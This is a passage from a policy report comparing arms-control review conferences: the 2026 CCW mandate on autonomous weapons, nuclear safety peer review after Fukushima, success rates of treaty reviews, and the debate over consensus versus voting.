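Supporters of new rules agree that existing law applies and already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. The two sides disagree over who decides whether a particular weapon can meet those standards. Under existing law each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, while a protocol could ban certain types for every state that joined it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty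 International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, also warns that armies will find the weapons harder to give up once they depend on them.

### From a protocol to an instrument

A procedural dispute disrupted the conference before it reached the subject of weapons. On the eve of the meeting, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the usual practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia did so on the first day and blocked the agenda (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The organisers cancelled some formal sessions, and delegates negotiated behind closed doors. Russia has used much the same objection to hold up the BWC's annual meetings.

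The most detailed account of the drafting is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His employer, Lex International, supports a treaty, and some of what he reports comes from conversations in corridors, but news reports agree with him on the main dispute. A clear majority initially backed the proposal for a protocol by 2028. The text then changed as follows:

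- By Thursday evening, the main passages were in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term that apparently nobody could explain, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols.
- During the night, this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that members would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
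- At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to all of the words removed in the last step, and its head of delegation is said to have told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations, which he did not name, had rejected the word "negotiate". Russia and the United States were the two main opponents. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could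 accept.

The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than the attention it received suggests, because diplomats also use "elaborate" for drafting treaties. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution instructing a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. Losing "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious, because without them the group could complete its task with a document that bans nothing.

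### The two-year mandate

Under the adopted decision, the experts must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that spells out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, what would help armies follow it, and whether members need to codify or develop it further. Members have not settled the instrument's legal nature, and the experts must also recommend its form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

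The group will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028, starting on 1 March 2027, and then report to the 2028 annual meeting. Members also formally endorsed the elements from September and created one full-time post in the small unit that supports the convention. Each year's ten days will cost an estimated $348,700, a small sum for talks that nearly every major military power attends.

The experts must now write the instrument itself, which goes beyond their 2023 mandate. The talks on explosive remnants of war are an encouraging precedent. Their 2002 negotiating mandate also referred only to "an instrument", and members adopted a protocol about a year later. But by then the main powers were willing to accept clean-up duties with generous exceptions. The United States and Russia have so far shown no such willingness on autonomous weapons.

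Either of them, or any other member, will be able to block a protocol at two points, because the expert group must adopt its report and recommendation by consensus and the annual meeting also decides by consensus. The 2028 deadline means members need not wait for the next review in 2031, but it leaves the decision to an annual meeting, and the one in 2025 lasted only 31 minutes.

Members of the review conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, dropped the opening part of the final declaration, and could not formally review how states were applying the convention and its protocols. The lack of a review was a real loss at a time when armies were using mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine. But the outcome also shows that a review conference can give a group new work even if it doesn't complete a review.

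### Achievement or missed opportunity

Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the mandate a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Thöni emphasised that members had agreed to start work on an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion. Nakamitsu was more guarded. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, but she said only that the possibility of one was "still open". She also regretted that the procedural disputes had prevented a review.

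The ICRC (2026) said it "regrets" that members failed to agree to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. It called this a missed opportunity but was encouraged by how many states supported negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who also chairs the BWC working group, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

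Thöni had chaired the conference and Nakamitsu's office serves the convention, so both had reason to present the result favorably. The campaigners had reason to stress what was missing, but their disappointment is easier to justify. A majority had wanted a protocol with a deadline and accepted a text with no commitment to a protocol or any prohibitions. But Løvold goes too far when he writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. The United States had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding document, but got two years and a mandate that requires the experts to consider a binding protocol. An unnamed diplomat from a country that wants new law may have summarized the result best, telling reporters that it was disappointing but could have been much worse.

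Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, and InfoCom reports similar advice from some observers and former military officials. The Ottawa and Oslo treaties show that willing states can produce a treaty text quickly. The 163 governments that voted in favor in October would be a strong starting point, though many of them might not sign a ban.

A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less influence on governments that don't join than the treaties on mines and cluster munitions did. Deminers can photograph a mine or an unexploded bomblet and often identify its type. Whether a drone chose its own target depends on its software and on what its operator did, and public information often doesn't settle that. A government outside the treaty could deny using an autonomous weapon, so critics would find it harder to embarrass that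 government.

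## Nuclear safety reviews after Fukushima

Members of an arms control treaty often suspect one another of cheating. Governments share more interests on reactor safety, because an accident in one country can spread fallout to its neighbours and turn voters elsewhere against nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety therefore gives some idea of what reviews can do in easier conditions.

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster (IAEA, 1994). In *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, Hibbs (2015) explains that members must maintain a high level of safety and oversight but need not meet specific technical benchmarks. The IAEA's detailed safety standards are voluntary.

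The convention has no inspectors and no penalties, so its effect depends almost entirely on the reviews. When Clinton (1995) asked the US Senate to approve it, he argued that governments would improve safety at home if they had to show at international meetings how they were complying.

### How a review works

The convention has 98 members, 37 of which have nuclear power plants that are operating, under construction or permanently closed. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), which members adopted at their latest review, gives the timetable for that review cycle.

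1. Each government writes a national report, due on 1 September 2025. It explains how the country applies each article and what it has done about problems that others raised at earlier reviews.
2. The other members read the reports and send written questions by 15 December. They sent 5,481 this time.
3. Governments answer by 16 March 2026.
4. The members meet in Vienna for two weeks in April. They spend the first week in seven country groups, each a mixture of states with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. A government presents its report to its group and takes further questions.
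5. The group agrees by consensus on a short report about each country. It can record a challenge the country faces, suggest an improvement or recognise a good practice that others might copy. In 2026 the groups recorded 164 challenges, 57 suggestions and 22 good practices, as well as 207 "areas of good performance".
6. In the second week all the members discuss issues that came up in several groups and adopt a summary report by consensus.

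In the next cycle, each national report has to respond to the challenges and suggestions from the last one. Regulators do much of the work. For example, the head of Britain's nuclear regulator helped present his country's report in 2026 (ONR, 2026). The questions therefore come largely from regulators in other countries, which is unusual among the treaties in this report.

Article 27 keeps the debates confidential. This may help regulators speak frankly, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they do.

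### What other governments told Japan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and about 160,000 people fled their homes. Japan was a party to the convention and had filed its reports.

At the 2008 review, the last before the accident, other members criticised Japan for being slow to overhaul a reporting system that had used falsified inspection data, and urged it to review how well its reactors could withstand earthquakes. Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* reports this from documents that a news agency obtained under a freedom of information law. In its next report, in 2010, Japan stated that it "has ensured implementation" of the convention. Hibbs thinks that in retrospect Japan had not met the requirements on siting and on the independence of its regulator.

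The reviewers had identified real weaknesses three years before the accident, but Japan could answer their criticism with an assurance that the other members had no way to test. The reviewers had not predicted the accident itself, since the documents mention earthquakes and the meltdowns followed a tsunami.

### New guidance in August 2012

Members held their regular review in April 2011, weeks after the accident, and agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting on its lessons. Sixty-four of the 75 members attended that meeting, held from 27 to 31 August 2012. The IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012) shows that they considered two ways of strengthening the convention.

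Members could change the guidance documents, which set out how to write a national report and how to run a review. Eleven members proposed revisions, which the meeting went through section by section and adopted by consensus. The new guidance encouraged governments to refer to the IAEA's standards in their reports and to reassess the safety of their plants periodically. Members also agreed on what the next reports should cover, including upgrades to existing plants, protection against natural hazards more severe than the original designs allowed for, and measures to keep regulators independent. These changes applied from the next review cycle and did not need ratification.

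The members' other choice was to amend the convention. In June 2011, three months after the accident, Russia had proposed requiring regular safety assessments of existing plants, as well as plant designs that could withstand several hazards at once. Switzerland went further in 2012. Under its proposal, outside experts would periodically review every member's regulator and plants, governments would publish their reports and the questions they received, and the debates would no longer be confidential.

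Members adopted neither proposal. They sent both to a working group and attached to their summary report a list of 15 objectives that each member "is encouraged to" pursue, among them hosting outside review missions and publishing national reports. According to Hibbs, China, India and the United States had already rejected compulsory IAEA reviews and standards as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

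### The Swiss amendment

In December 2013 Switzerland tried again with a much shorter proposal, a single new paragraph for Article 18 on plant design. It would have required members to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. Its controversial last sentence would have required members to apply the same objectives to existing plants in order to identify and make appropriate improvements.

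Members had already agreed on very similar wording in paragraph 17 of their 2012 summary report, which said that regulators "should" apply these objectives at existing plants. The Swiss text changed "should" to "shall". ENSI's *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014), a statement by the Swiss regulator, also reports that other governments broadly accepted the content but resisted changing the treaty.

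The convention's amendment rule gave the Swiss a way around this resistance. If members at a review can't agree on an amendment, two-thirds of those present and voting can send it to a diplomatic conference, a separate meeting held within a year. At the review in March and April 2014, the Swiss and their European supporters called a vote and won. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them.

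The amendment still had to pass two harder stages, adoption and ratification. Without consensus, the conference could adopt it only with the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 52 of the 77 at that time. It would then take effect once three-quarters of the members, or 58, had ratified it, and it would apply only to those that had.

### Why the United States and Russia objected

The United States had more reactors than any other country, and many were old. American officials feared that the amendment would force some plants to close, because modern safety features would be too expensive to add or would not fit. European regulators had for years made owners continually upgrade their plants. American regulators preferred cheaper measures that they considered just as effective. Bloomberg reported in October 2014 that the French operator was spending about $13 billion on its 59 reactors, partly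 on bunkers for back-up power, while American companies planned to spend about $3 billion on portable generators and cooling reserves for about 100. By these figures, France was spending roughly seven times as much per reactor, though other estimates at the time put it at four or five times.

American officials also worried about their industry's reputation if the amendment passed and the United States did not follow it. Some reactor designs keep a melted core inside the reactor vessel and others catch it underneath, and Hibbs writes that manufacturers pressed their governments to make sure the new rules wouldn't single out their own technology.

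Russia's position is harder to explain, since Russia had itself proposed binding changes in 2011. It exported more reactors than any other country, which may have made it wary of rules written by Europeans. In *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov* (2015), its envoy said afterwards that a main result for Russia was that members had preserved the convention's integrity and avoided a split.

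The opponents' main legal argument was that the amendment could split the treaty's members. Parliaments could take many years to consider it, and in the meantime some members would have the new duties and others only the old ones. A state that never ratified would keep the old ones permanently. Hibbs points out that a 2005 amendment to a treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material was still not in force ten years later. In *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015), a senior American official said that ratification would have distracted members from getting everyone to take part fully in the reviews. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who led the talks, warned against a "two tiered, two speed, two system regime".

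The delay was a problem, but the danger of two tiers seems exaggerated. CCW members have operated under different sets of duties for decades. Nuclear safety also already had two tiers, because the European Union had tightened its own law with a directive in July 2014. The Egmont Institute's *The Nuclear Safety Framework in the European Union after Fukushima* (2014) describes how the directive, adopted quite rapidly, set new safety objectives for plants over their whole lifetime and made national regulators more independent.

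### The Vienna Declaration

Grossi's working group met at least eight times before the conference. Its participants agreed that the conference should proceed by consensus, so the Swiss gave up the option of another vote. The conference had been expected to last up to five days but finished in one, on 9 February 2015. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), members concluded that they could not agree on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which Grossi had proposed in its place.

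| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on members that ratified it | A political commitment by all members |
| New plants | Prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination outside the plant | Much the same, and also avoid early releases |
| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives to find and make appropriate improvements | Assess safety regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time |
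| Start | After 58 ratifications | At once, beginning with the reports for the 2017 review |

Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, said that without the support of the major nuclear countries "the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide wasn't achieved", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. But in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* he called the result a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety. Both views are defensible, since the amendment failed but members would have had little reason to negotiate a declaration without the 2014 vote. Wanner also acknowledged that too many countries could not have ratified the amendment for domestic reasons, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*.

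The declaration added little of substance for existing plants. Articles 6 and 14 of the convention already required safety assessments throughout a plant's life and "all reasonably practicable improvements" to plants that were running when a country joined. The declaration's new demands were mostly about reporting. Governments were to describe in their national reports how they applied the principles and what improvements they had planned for existing plants, and members would examine one another's technical standards at the 2017 review.

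Members have kept to this at least formally. They reviewed reports from 79 countries in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA calls for ‘commitment and vigilance’ on safety*. They reaffirmed the principles in 2023, at a joint meeting that combined two reviews after the pandemic, and their 2026 summary report states that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with them. In its national report, the United Arab Emirates presented its application of the declaration as part of its record, according to WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear safety at International Review Meeting* (2026). All four of its reactors are recent, so upgrading old plants is hardly an issue there.

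These are governments' own accounts. The 2026 summary report doesn't identify any country that fell short of the principles or count the upgrades that followed from them. Other factors also explain much of the engineering work. Grossi told the 2015 conference that nearly all members with nuclear plants had already reassessed the plants' safety or promised to, and European operators had to comply with the EU directive. The declaration clearly affected what governments write about, but there is no good evidence that it made any reactor safer.

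### The review of April 2026

Attendance at the latest review was good, and 87 of the 98 members took part. Participation in the earlier stages was less complete.

| Stage of the 2026 review | Members that fell short | Share of the 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Filed no national report | 13 | 13% |
| Filed a report late | 11 | 11% |
| Asked no written questions | 33 | 34% |
| Did not attend | 11 | 11% |
| Attended but gave no presentation | 8 | 8% |

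Governments answered about 96% of the written questions on time, and only 79 went unanswered. Thirteen members filed no report, but this matters less than it might because none of them has a nuclear power plant. It is more worrying that China filed late and that Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, was one of three members that did not answer the questions put to them.

Members acknowledged in the summary report that a "relatively high number" of them had only partly met their review obligations. The presidents of the two previous meetings had said the same. The convention provides no remedies beyond encouragement and more training.

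The war in Ukraine could have caused more serious trouble. Russia had tried to report on the Zaporizhzhia plant, which its forces occupy. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued that only Ukraine was entitled to do so and that Russia's attempt could undermine the whole peer review. NPT members had failed to adopt a final document in 2022 because of a dispute over the same plant, but the countries at the review meeting adopted their summary report by consensus. It records that an unnamed member had lost control of a nuclear installation through armed conflict and could only partly meet its obligations. A footnote refers readers to the president's separate report for statements by governments that disagreed. Consensus was possible partly because the summary report contains few new commitments, so a government had less to gain by blocking it.

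Openness has improved somewhat since 2012, when members were only encouraged to publish their reports. The IAEA now posts each national report on its public website 90 days after the review unless the government concerned objects. This achieves part of what Switzerland wanted in its first amendment, without changing the treaty.

ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* says that members will also consider, at the suggestion of France, Japan and Canada, which types of reactor should count as a "nuclear installation" under the convention. So far they have only asked their officers to consider setting aside time at a preparatory meeting to discuss how to address the question. The next review is in April 2029.

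### Whether peer review makes reactors safer

Supporters argue that peer review works through embarrassment and learning. A regulator who hears the same concern from many countries has a reason to act and can cite the criticism when asking for money or legal powers at home. Members can also quickly change what they ask each other to report. After Fukushima they had new reporting guidance within 18 months, while the amendment would have needed 58 ratifications before it bound anyone. The process also gives newcomers regular contact with experienced regulators, and seven countries joined between the 2023 and 2026 reviews.

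The 2012 report offers some support for this view. Members had used different methods to check their plants after the accident but reached similar conclusions, and many were making the same improvements. However, Jacques Regaldo, who chaired the World Association of Nuclear Operators, complained in the World Energy Council's *Prospects low for international nuclear safety standards* that each state had carried out these checks by its own rules and that "everyone used different criteria". Even the country groups apply different standards when they award good practices, despite new checklists meant to ensure consistency.

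Hibbs thinks the convention may have raised governments' aspirations but says its success "can't really be quantified". Severe accidents are so rare that comparing countries' records before and after they joined would show little. Regulators also learn from IAEA missions, from one another and from their own mistakes, so the effect of the reviews is hard to isolate.

Japan's case remains the best evidence against relying on peer review alone. Other members raised relevant problems, but the process left Japan to decide how to respond. This suggests the reviews can help regulators that want to improve but do little about those that are too close to the industry or unwilling to hear criticism.

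The Swiss amendment would not necessarily have solved this. It would have obliged members to improve old plants, but its wording let them decide which improvements were "appropriate", and they would have checked one another's compliance through the same reports and questions. Its main effect would probably have been in countries where courts and regulators treat treaty duties as law. The academic article *By accident or by design* argues for international monitoring and verification, which would address the weakness more directly. The closest proposal put to members was Switzerland's first, in 2012, for periodic reviews by outside experts. Governments with nuclear plants are still only encouraged to invite such reviews.

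## When reviews add something and when they do not

Nuclear safety reviews usually end in an agreed report, partly because the report requires little of anyone. The four weapons treaties have a less consistent record. Their members have held 32 review conferences since 1975, and the table lists the most substantial addition they made at each.

"Yes" in the second column means that members agreed on a final document covering the whole treaty. For the NPT up to 2015, these entries follow UNODA's list. General appeals, renewals of existing arrangements and small decisions about further meetings do not count as additions. A mandate counts as carried out if the group produced what members had asked for, even if nothing came of it later. These are judgements, and a stricter reader would change a few.

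| Conference | Full final document | Heaviest addition | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT 1975 | Yes | None | – |
| NPT 1980 | No | None | – |
| NPT 1985 | Yes | None | – |
| NPT 1990 | No | None | – |
| NPT 1995 | No | Binding decision: the treaty becomes permanent | Yes |
| NPT 2000 | Yes | Political commitment: 13 disarmament steps | Mostly not |
| NPT 2005 | No | None | – |
| NPT 2010 | Yes | Political commitment: 64 actions | In part |
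| NPT 2015 | No | None | – |
| NPT 2022 | No | Mandate: group on the review process | No, the group could not agree |
| NPT 2026 | No | None | – |
| BWC 1980 | Yes | Understanding: a member can request a consultative meeting | Yes, first used in 1997 |
| BWC 1986 | Yes | Reporting duty: annual declarations | In part, since most members did not file |
| BWC 1991 | Yes | Mandate: expert study of verification | Yes, in 1993 |
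| BWC 1996 | Yes | Understanding: use violates the treaty | Yes, later reviews repeated it |
| BWC 2001–02 | No | Mandate: annual meetings on set topics | Yes |
| BWC 2006 | Yes | New body: the Implementation Support Unit | Yes |
| BWC 2011 | Yes | Reporting duty: revised declaration forms | Yes |
| BWC 2016 | Yes | None | – |
| BWC 2022 | No | Mandate: working group on seven topics | Unfinished in early December 2026 |
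| CWC 2003 | Yes | Mandate: two action plans | Yes, that October |
| CWC 2008 | Yes | None | – |
| CWC 2013 | Yes | Political commitment: guidelines on admitting outside groups | In part, with disputes in 2023 |
| CWC 2018 | No | None | – |
| CWC 2023 | No | None | – |
| CCW 1995–96 | Yes | Binding law: protocols on lasers and mines | Yes |
| CCW 2001 | Yes | Binding law: extension to civil wars | Yes |
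| CCW 2006 | Yes | Mandate: expert talks on cluster munitions | Yes, but no protocol followed |
| CCW 2011 | Yes | None | – |
| CCW 2016 | Yes | Mandate: expert group on autonomous weapons | Yes |
| CCW 2021 | Yes | None | – |
| CCW 2026 | No | Mandate: an instrument on autonomous weapons | Work starts in March 2027 |

### How often reviews succeed

Members agreed on a full final document at 20 of the 32 conferences and added something at 19.

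| Group | Conferences | Full final document | Any addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 11 | 4 (36%) | 4 (36%) |
| BWC | 9 | 7 (78%) | 8 (89%) |
| CWC | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 (40%) |
| CCW | 7 | 6 (86%) | 5 (71%) |
| All treaties, 1975–1990 | 6 | 4 (67%) | 2 (33%) |
| All treaties, 1991–2002 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 7 (100%) |
| All treaties, 2003–2013 | 9 | 8 (89%) | 6 (67%) |
| All treaties, 2014–2026 | 10 | 3 (30%) | 4 (40%) |
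| All | 32 | 20 (63%) | 19 (59%) |

These percentages rest on very few cases, so one different result would move the CWC's rates by 20 points. The conferences are also not independent of one another, because the same governments attend them and a single war can spoil several.

The overall rate of additions makes the reviews look more productive than they were, since most of the additions were minor. Only four were binding or created a new body: the NPT's extension in 1995, the CCW's protocols of 1995 and 1996, the CCW's extension to civil wars in 2001, and the BWC's support unit in 2006. Counting the NPT's extension is generous, because it prolonged old duties and created no new ones. None of the 15 conferences held since 2006 has added anything of comparable weight.

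Members fully carried out 12 of the 17 additions whose outcome is known. Five of the six mandates that have ended produced what members had asked for, but members fully kept only one of the five political commitments and reporting duties, which was to revise some forms. One would expect this difference, because a group can meet and write a report without any government changing its weapons policy.

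### Adding without reviewing

A conference can achieve something without producing a full final document. Members adopted notable additions at five of the 12 conferences without a full document, while six of the 20 full documents came with no notable addition.

The BWC review of 2022 and the CCW review of 2026 are the clearest recent examples. In both, members dropped the assessment of how the treaty was working but kept the decision about future work. Assessing a treaty means describing what governments have done, and with Russia at war in Ukraine, members had little chance of agreeing on a description. A mandate for further talks is easier to accept because each government can still hope to get its way in them.

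Members lose something when they skip the assessment, because new mandates are a poor substitute for discussing violations at the one meeting meant for it.

NPT members have long made similar compromises to get a document at all, so the treaty's four successes in the table are less complete than they look. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* counts only the 2000 text as fully negotiated, comprehensive and based on consensus. The 1975 document had caveats, and in 1985 members recorded their disagreement over a test ban so openly that one scholar called the result a "bogus consensus". In 2010 the president took responsibility for the part that reviewed the past.

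### Testing four explanations

Members worked by consensus at all 32 conferences, so the consensus rule, which people who follow these conferences blame most often, cannot by itself explain why some succeeded and others failed. Differences in the written rules don't explain this either. The NPT and the CWC both allow a vote on substance and have the lowest rates of additions, while CCW members have no agreed way to vote and produced the most new law. Consensus gives each member a veto, but the veto matters a great deal only when some member has much reason to object.

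Relations among the major powers more closely match the dates when reviews added something. Members added something at all seven conferences held between 1991 and 2002, when Moscow and Washington were on fairly good terms. Since 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, they have added something at four of ten conferences, and all four additions were mandates to hold talks.

There are exceptions, though. BWC members agreed on a final declaration in March 1980, three months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, while the NPT review of 1990 failed as the Cold War was ending. UNODA says the NPT's disputes have centred on whether the nuclear powers had done enough, which divides those powers from the other members more than from each other. In November 2026, the United States and Russia both resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. It seems more accurate to say that reviews add things when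 no major power objects, and that good relations make this more likely. Early reviews may also have made the easiest additions, such as banning blinding lasers, which no major army relied on, leaving harder ones for later.

The evidence that an expiring term gives bargaining power comes from one conference, the NPT's in 1995. It is a good case because the nuclear powers' wish for permanence led fairly directly to the promises they made. But an expiry date gives bargaining power only if powerful states want to keep what expires. The mandate of the BWC's support unit also runs out at every review, and members have renewed it three times without anyone getting much in return, presumably because no major power would be badly hurt by losing three or four staff. An expiry date can also help a body's opponents. The joint UN–OPCW investigation in Syria ended in 2017 because it needed renewal and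 Russia could veto it.

A standing body affects whether a regime can grow when its reviews fail. CWC members added little at their reviews but created an investigation team and tightened the chemical lists at other sessions, and the IAEA's Board strengthened nuclear inspections between NPT reviews. Albalawi and Burck suggest that votes are easier at the OPCW's annual sessions partly because these mostly handle procedure and operations, while reviews take up fundamental questions of what the treaty means. BWC members have no such body and have had almost nowhere else to make additions, which probably helps explain why their reviews have the highest rate of them.

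Regular meetings alone are not enough for a regime to grow. BWC and CCW members also meet every year, but they decide by consensus, and one persistent objector has reduced both meetings to formalities. The OPCW and the IAEA's Board have permanent staff and can decide by vote. Two such organizations are too few to show how much of their growth came from the staff and how much from the voting.

Relations among the major powers are the best guide to whether a review will succeed, and a standing body that can vote is the best protection when one fails. An expiring treaty term also has real power, but the evidence for this rests on a single case.

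### Treaties that went to a vote

Voting is the obvious remedy when one objector can block a text. Supporters of two treaties turned to a vote after consensus negotiations failed, and the results show how much a vote can achieve.

India blocked the test-ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996. Australia then submitted the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Ebo and Prizeman recount how nervous governments were about bypassing the Conference. Russia accepted the move only because of the "exceptional nature of the situation", and even Australia said it should not set a precedent.

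The vote allowed the test ban treaty to be adopted despite India's veto of the text, but India can still stop it from taking effect because it is one of the 44 states that must ratify it first. Several governments, including Britain, China and Russia, had insisted on a list that covered every state with significant nuclear technology. Nearly 180 states have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 are not among them. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

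The vote still produced an agreed text and a basis for the monitoring network. In the following 25 years, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear explosions. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, since the five recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing before the Assembly voted.

The Arms Trade Treaty did better. It requires governments to assess whether weapons they export might be used for war crimes or other serious abuses, and to refuse the sale if the risk is too high. The United States had insisted in 2009 that the negotiations work by consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will (2009). The first conference, in July 2012, ended without a text. At the second, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final draft. Some delegations argued that the president could still declare consensus because support was overwhelming, but he ruled that he could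 not. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

This treaty could take effect once any 50 states had ratified it, and it did so in December 2014. It now has more than 110 members, including Britain, France and Germany. China abstained in the 2013 vote but joined in 2020. Russia has never signed, and the United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. Russia and the United States account for roughly half of the world's exports of major weapons. India and Saudi Arabia, two of the largest buyers, have not joined either.

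| | Test-ban treaty | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who blocked consensus | India | Iran, North Korea, Syria |
| General Assembly vote | 158 to 3 in 1996 | 154 to 3 in 2013 |
| Condition for taking effect | Ratification by 44 named states | Ratification by any 50 states |
| In force | No | Since December 2014 |
| Major states not bound | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, India |

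Voting therefore broke the deadlock over the text in both cases, but it did not get the holdouts to join. The outcomes differed because the treaties had different conditions for taking effect. If a treaty names the states that must ratify it, a holdout among them can keep it from taking effect for anyone, whereas a treaty that requires ratification by any 50 states can take effect without the holdouts.

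States that stay out of a treaty at first may join later. The NPT reached the General Assembly without consensus, and members adopted it in 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to PIR Center's *The Experience of the NPT Review Process and the 2022 Review Conference* (2023). France abstained but joined in 1992, as did China, and the treaty now covers nearly every state. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union supported the NPT from the start, and France and China could join without giving up their weapons.

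A majority can also write a treaty without the objectors, as it did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Governments adopted it by 122 votes to 1, and none of the five recognised nuclear powers took part in the talks. The treaty's members have since made every decision by consensus, although their rules allow a two-thirds vote. Ebo and Prizeman see the same pattern in other instruments, which governments adopt by vote and then run by consensus.

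Unlike the four treaties, the UN's programme of action on small arms, a non-binding plan from 2001, has had a vote at a review conference. The first review, in 2006, failed partly because of disagreement over civilian gun ownership, and nobody called for a vote. At the third, in 2018, two states objected to paragraphs mentioning ammunition. Members voted to keep the paragraphs and then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none. Later meetings returned to consensus. So a single vote needn't stop members from reaching agreement afterwards, at least when the dispute is over a few sentences about ammunition in a non-binding text.

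### The argument over consensus

The usual defence of consensus is that governments will not carry out security measures they have opposed. Ebo and Prizeman accept this for nuclear disarmament in particular, because only the states that have the weapons can give them up. Disarmament Insight (2012) adds that consensus tends to produce balanced texts that last longer, and that it leaves no resentful minority. Diplomats can also reuse wording adopted by consensus in later negotiations without arguing over it again, whereas they are less likely to treat wording adopted by vote as agreed.

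Critics reply that governments use the consensus rule for purposes it was not meant to serve. In the Conference on Disarmament, one member has for years blocked the start of talks on fissile material. UNIDIR's *Breaking the ice in the Conference on Disarmament* (2023) argues that this state could have defended its interests inside the negotiation. Other states that dislike the proposed treaty can stay quiet while one delegation objects. *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* attributes the forum's paralysis to an extreme version of the rule and to members' habit of putting national preferences before any common interest.

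The Carnegie Endowment (2013) puts more weight on the second of those causes. Governments hold intransigent positions, and their votes in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where no country has a veto, show deep divisions on many of the same subjects. This is a good reason not to expect too much from new rules. But the old rules are still a problem, because a committee that votes can at least record where the majority stands and start work.

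Disarmament Insight is sympathetic to consensus but identifies the same problem as the critics do. Members of the Conference on Disarmament are deadlocked over the terms for starting to negotiate a treaty, not over its content. A government that fears a treaty can refuse to join it, so it has a much weaker claim to prevent others from discussing it.

Several proposals build on this distinction. A commission chaired by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, recommended that the Conference adopt its work programme and procedural decisions by a two-thirds vote, as UNIDIR's *Disarmament machinery* (2023) reports. Ebo and Prizeman suggest keeping consensus for measures that governments must carry out at home and lowering the threshold for political declarations. Some members resist any such change, even on trivial administrative matters. They fear a "slippery slope" to votes on disarmament itself,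 according to UNIDIR's *Transforming the Conference on Disarmament* (2023).

In *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, Elvira Rosert proposes that the CCW decide substantive matters by a two-thirds vote while still aiming for consensus. The CCW's custom of consensus dates from 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. In 1995 the UN's legal office advised that later conferences were free to choose another method. On Rosert's reading, a majority of members could introduce two-thirds voting.

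Rosert wants negotiations to stay in the CCW partly because years of hearing the same arguments can gradually change the minds of governments that oppose a ban. But those governments attend knowing that they can't be outvoted, so her proposal might cause some to leave. Russia, however, has stayed in the OPCW even though members have voted repeatedly since 2018.

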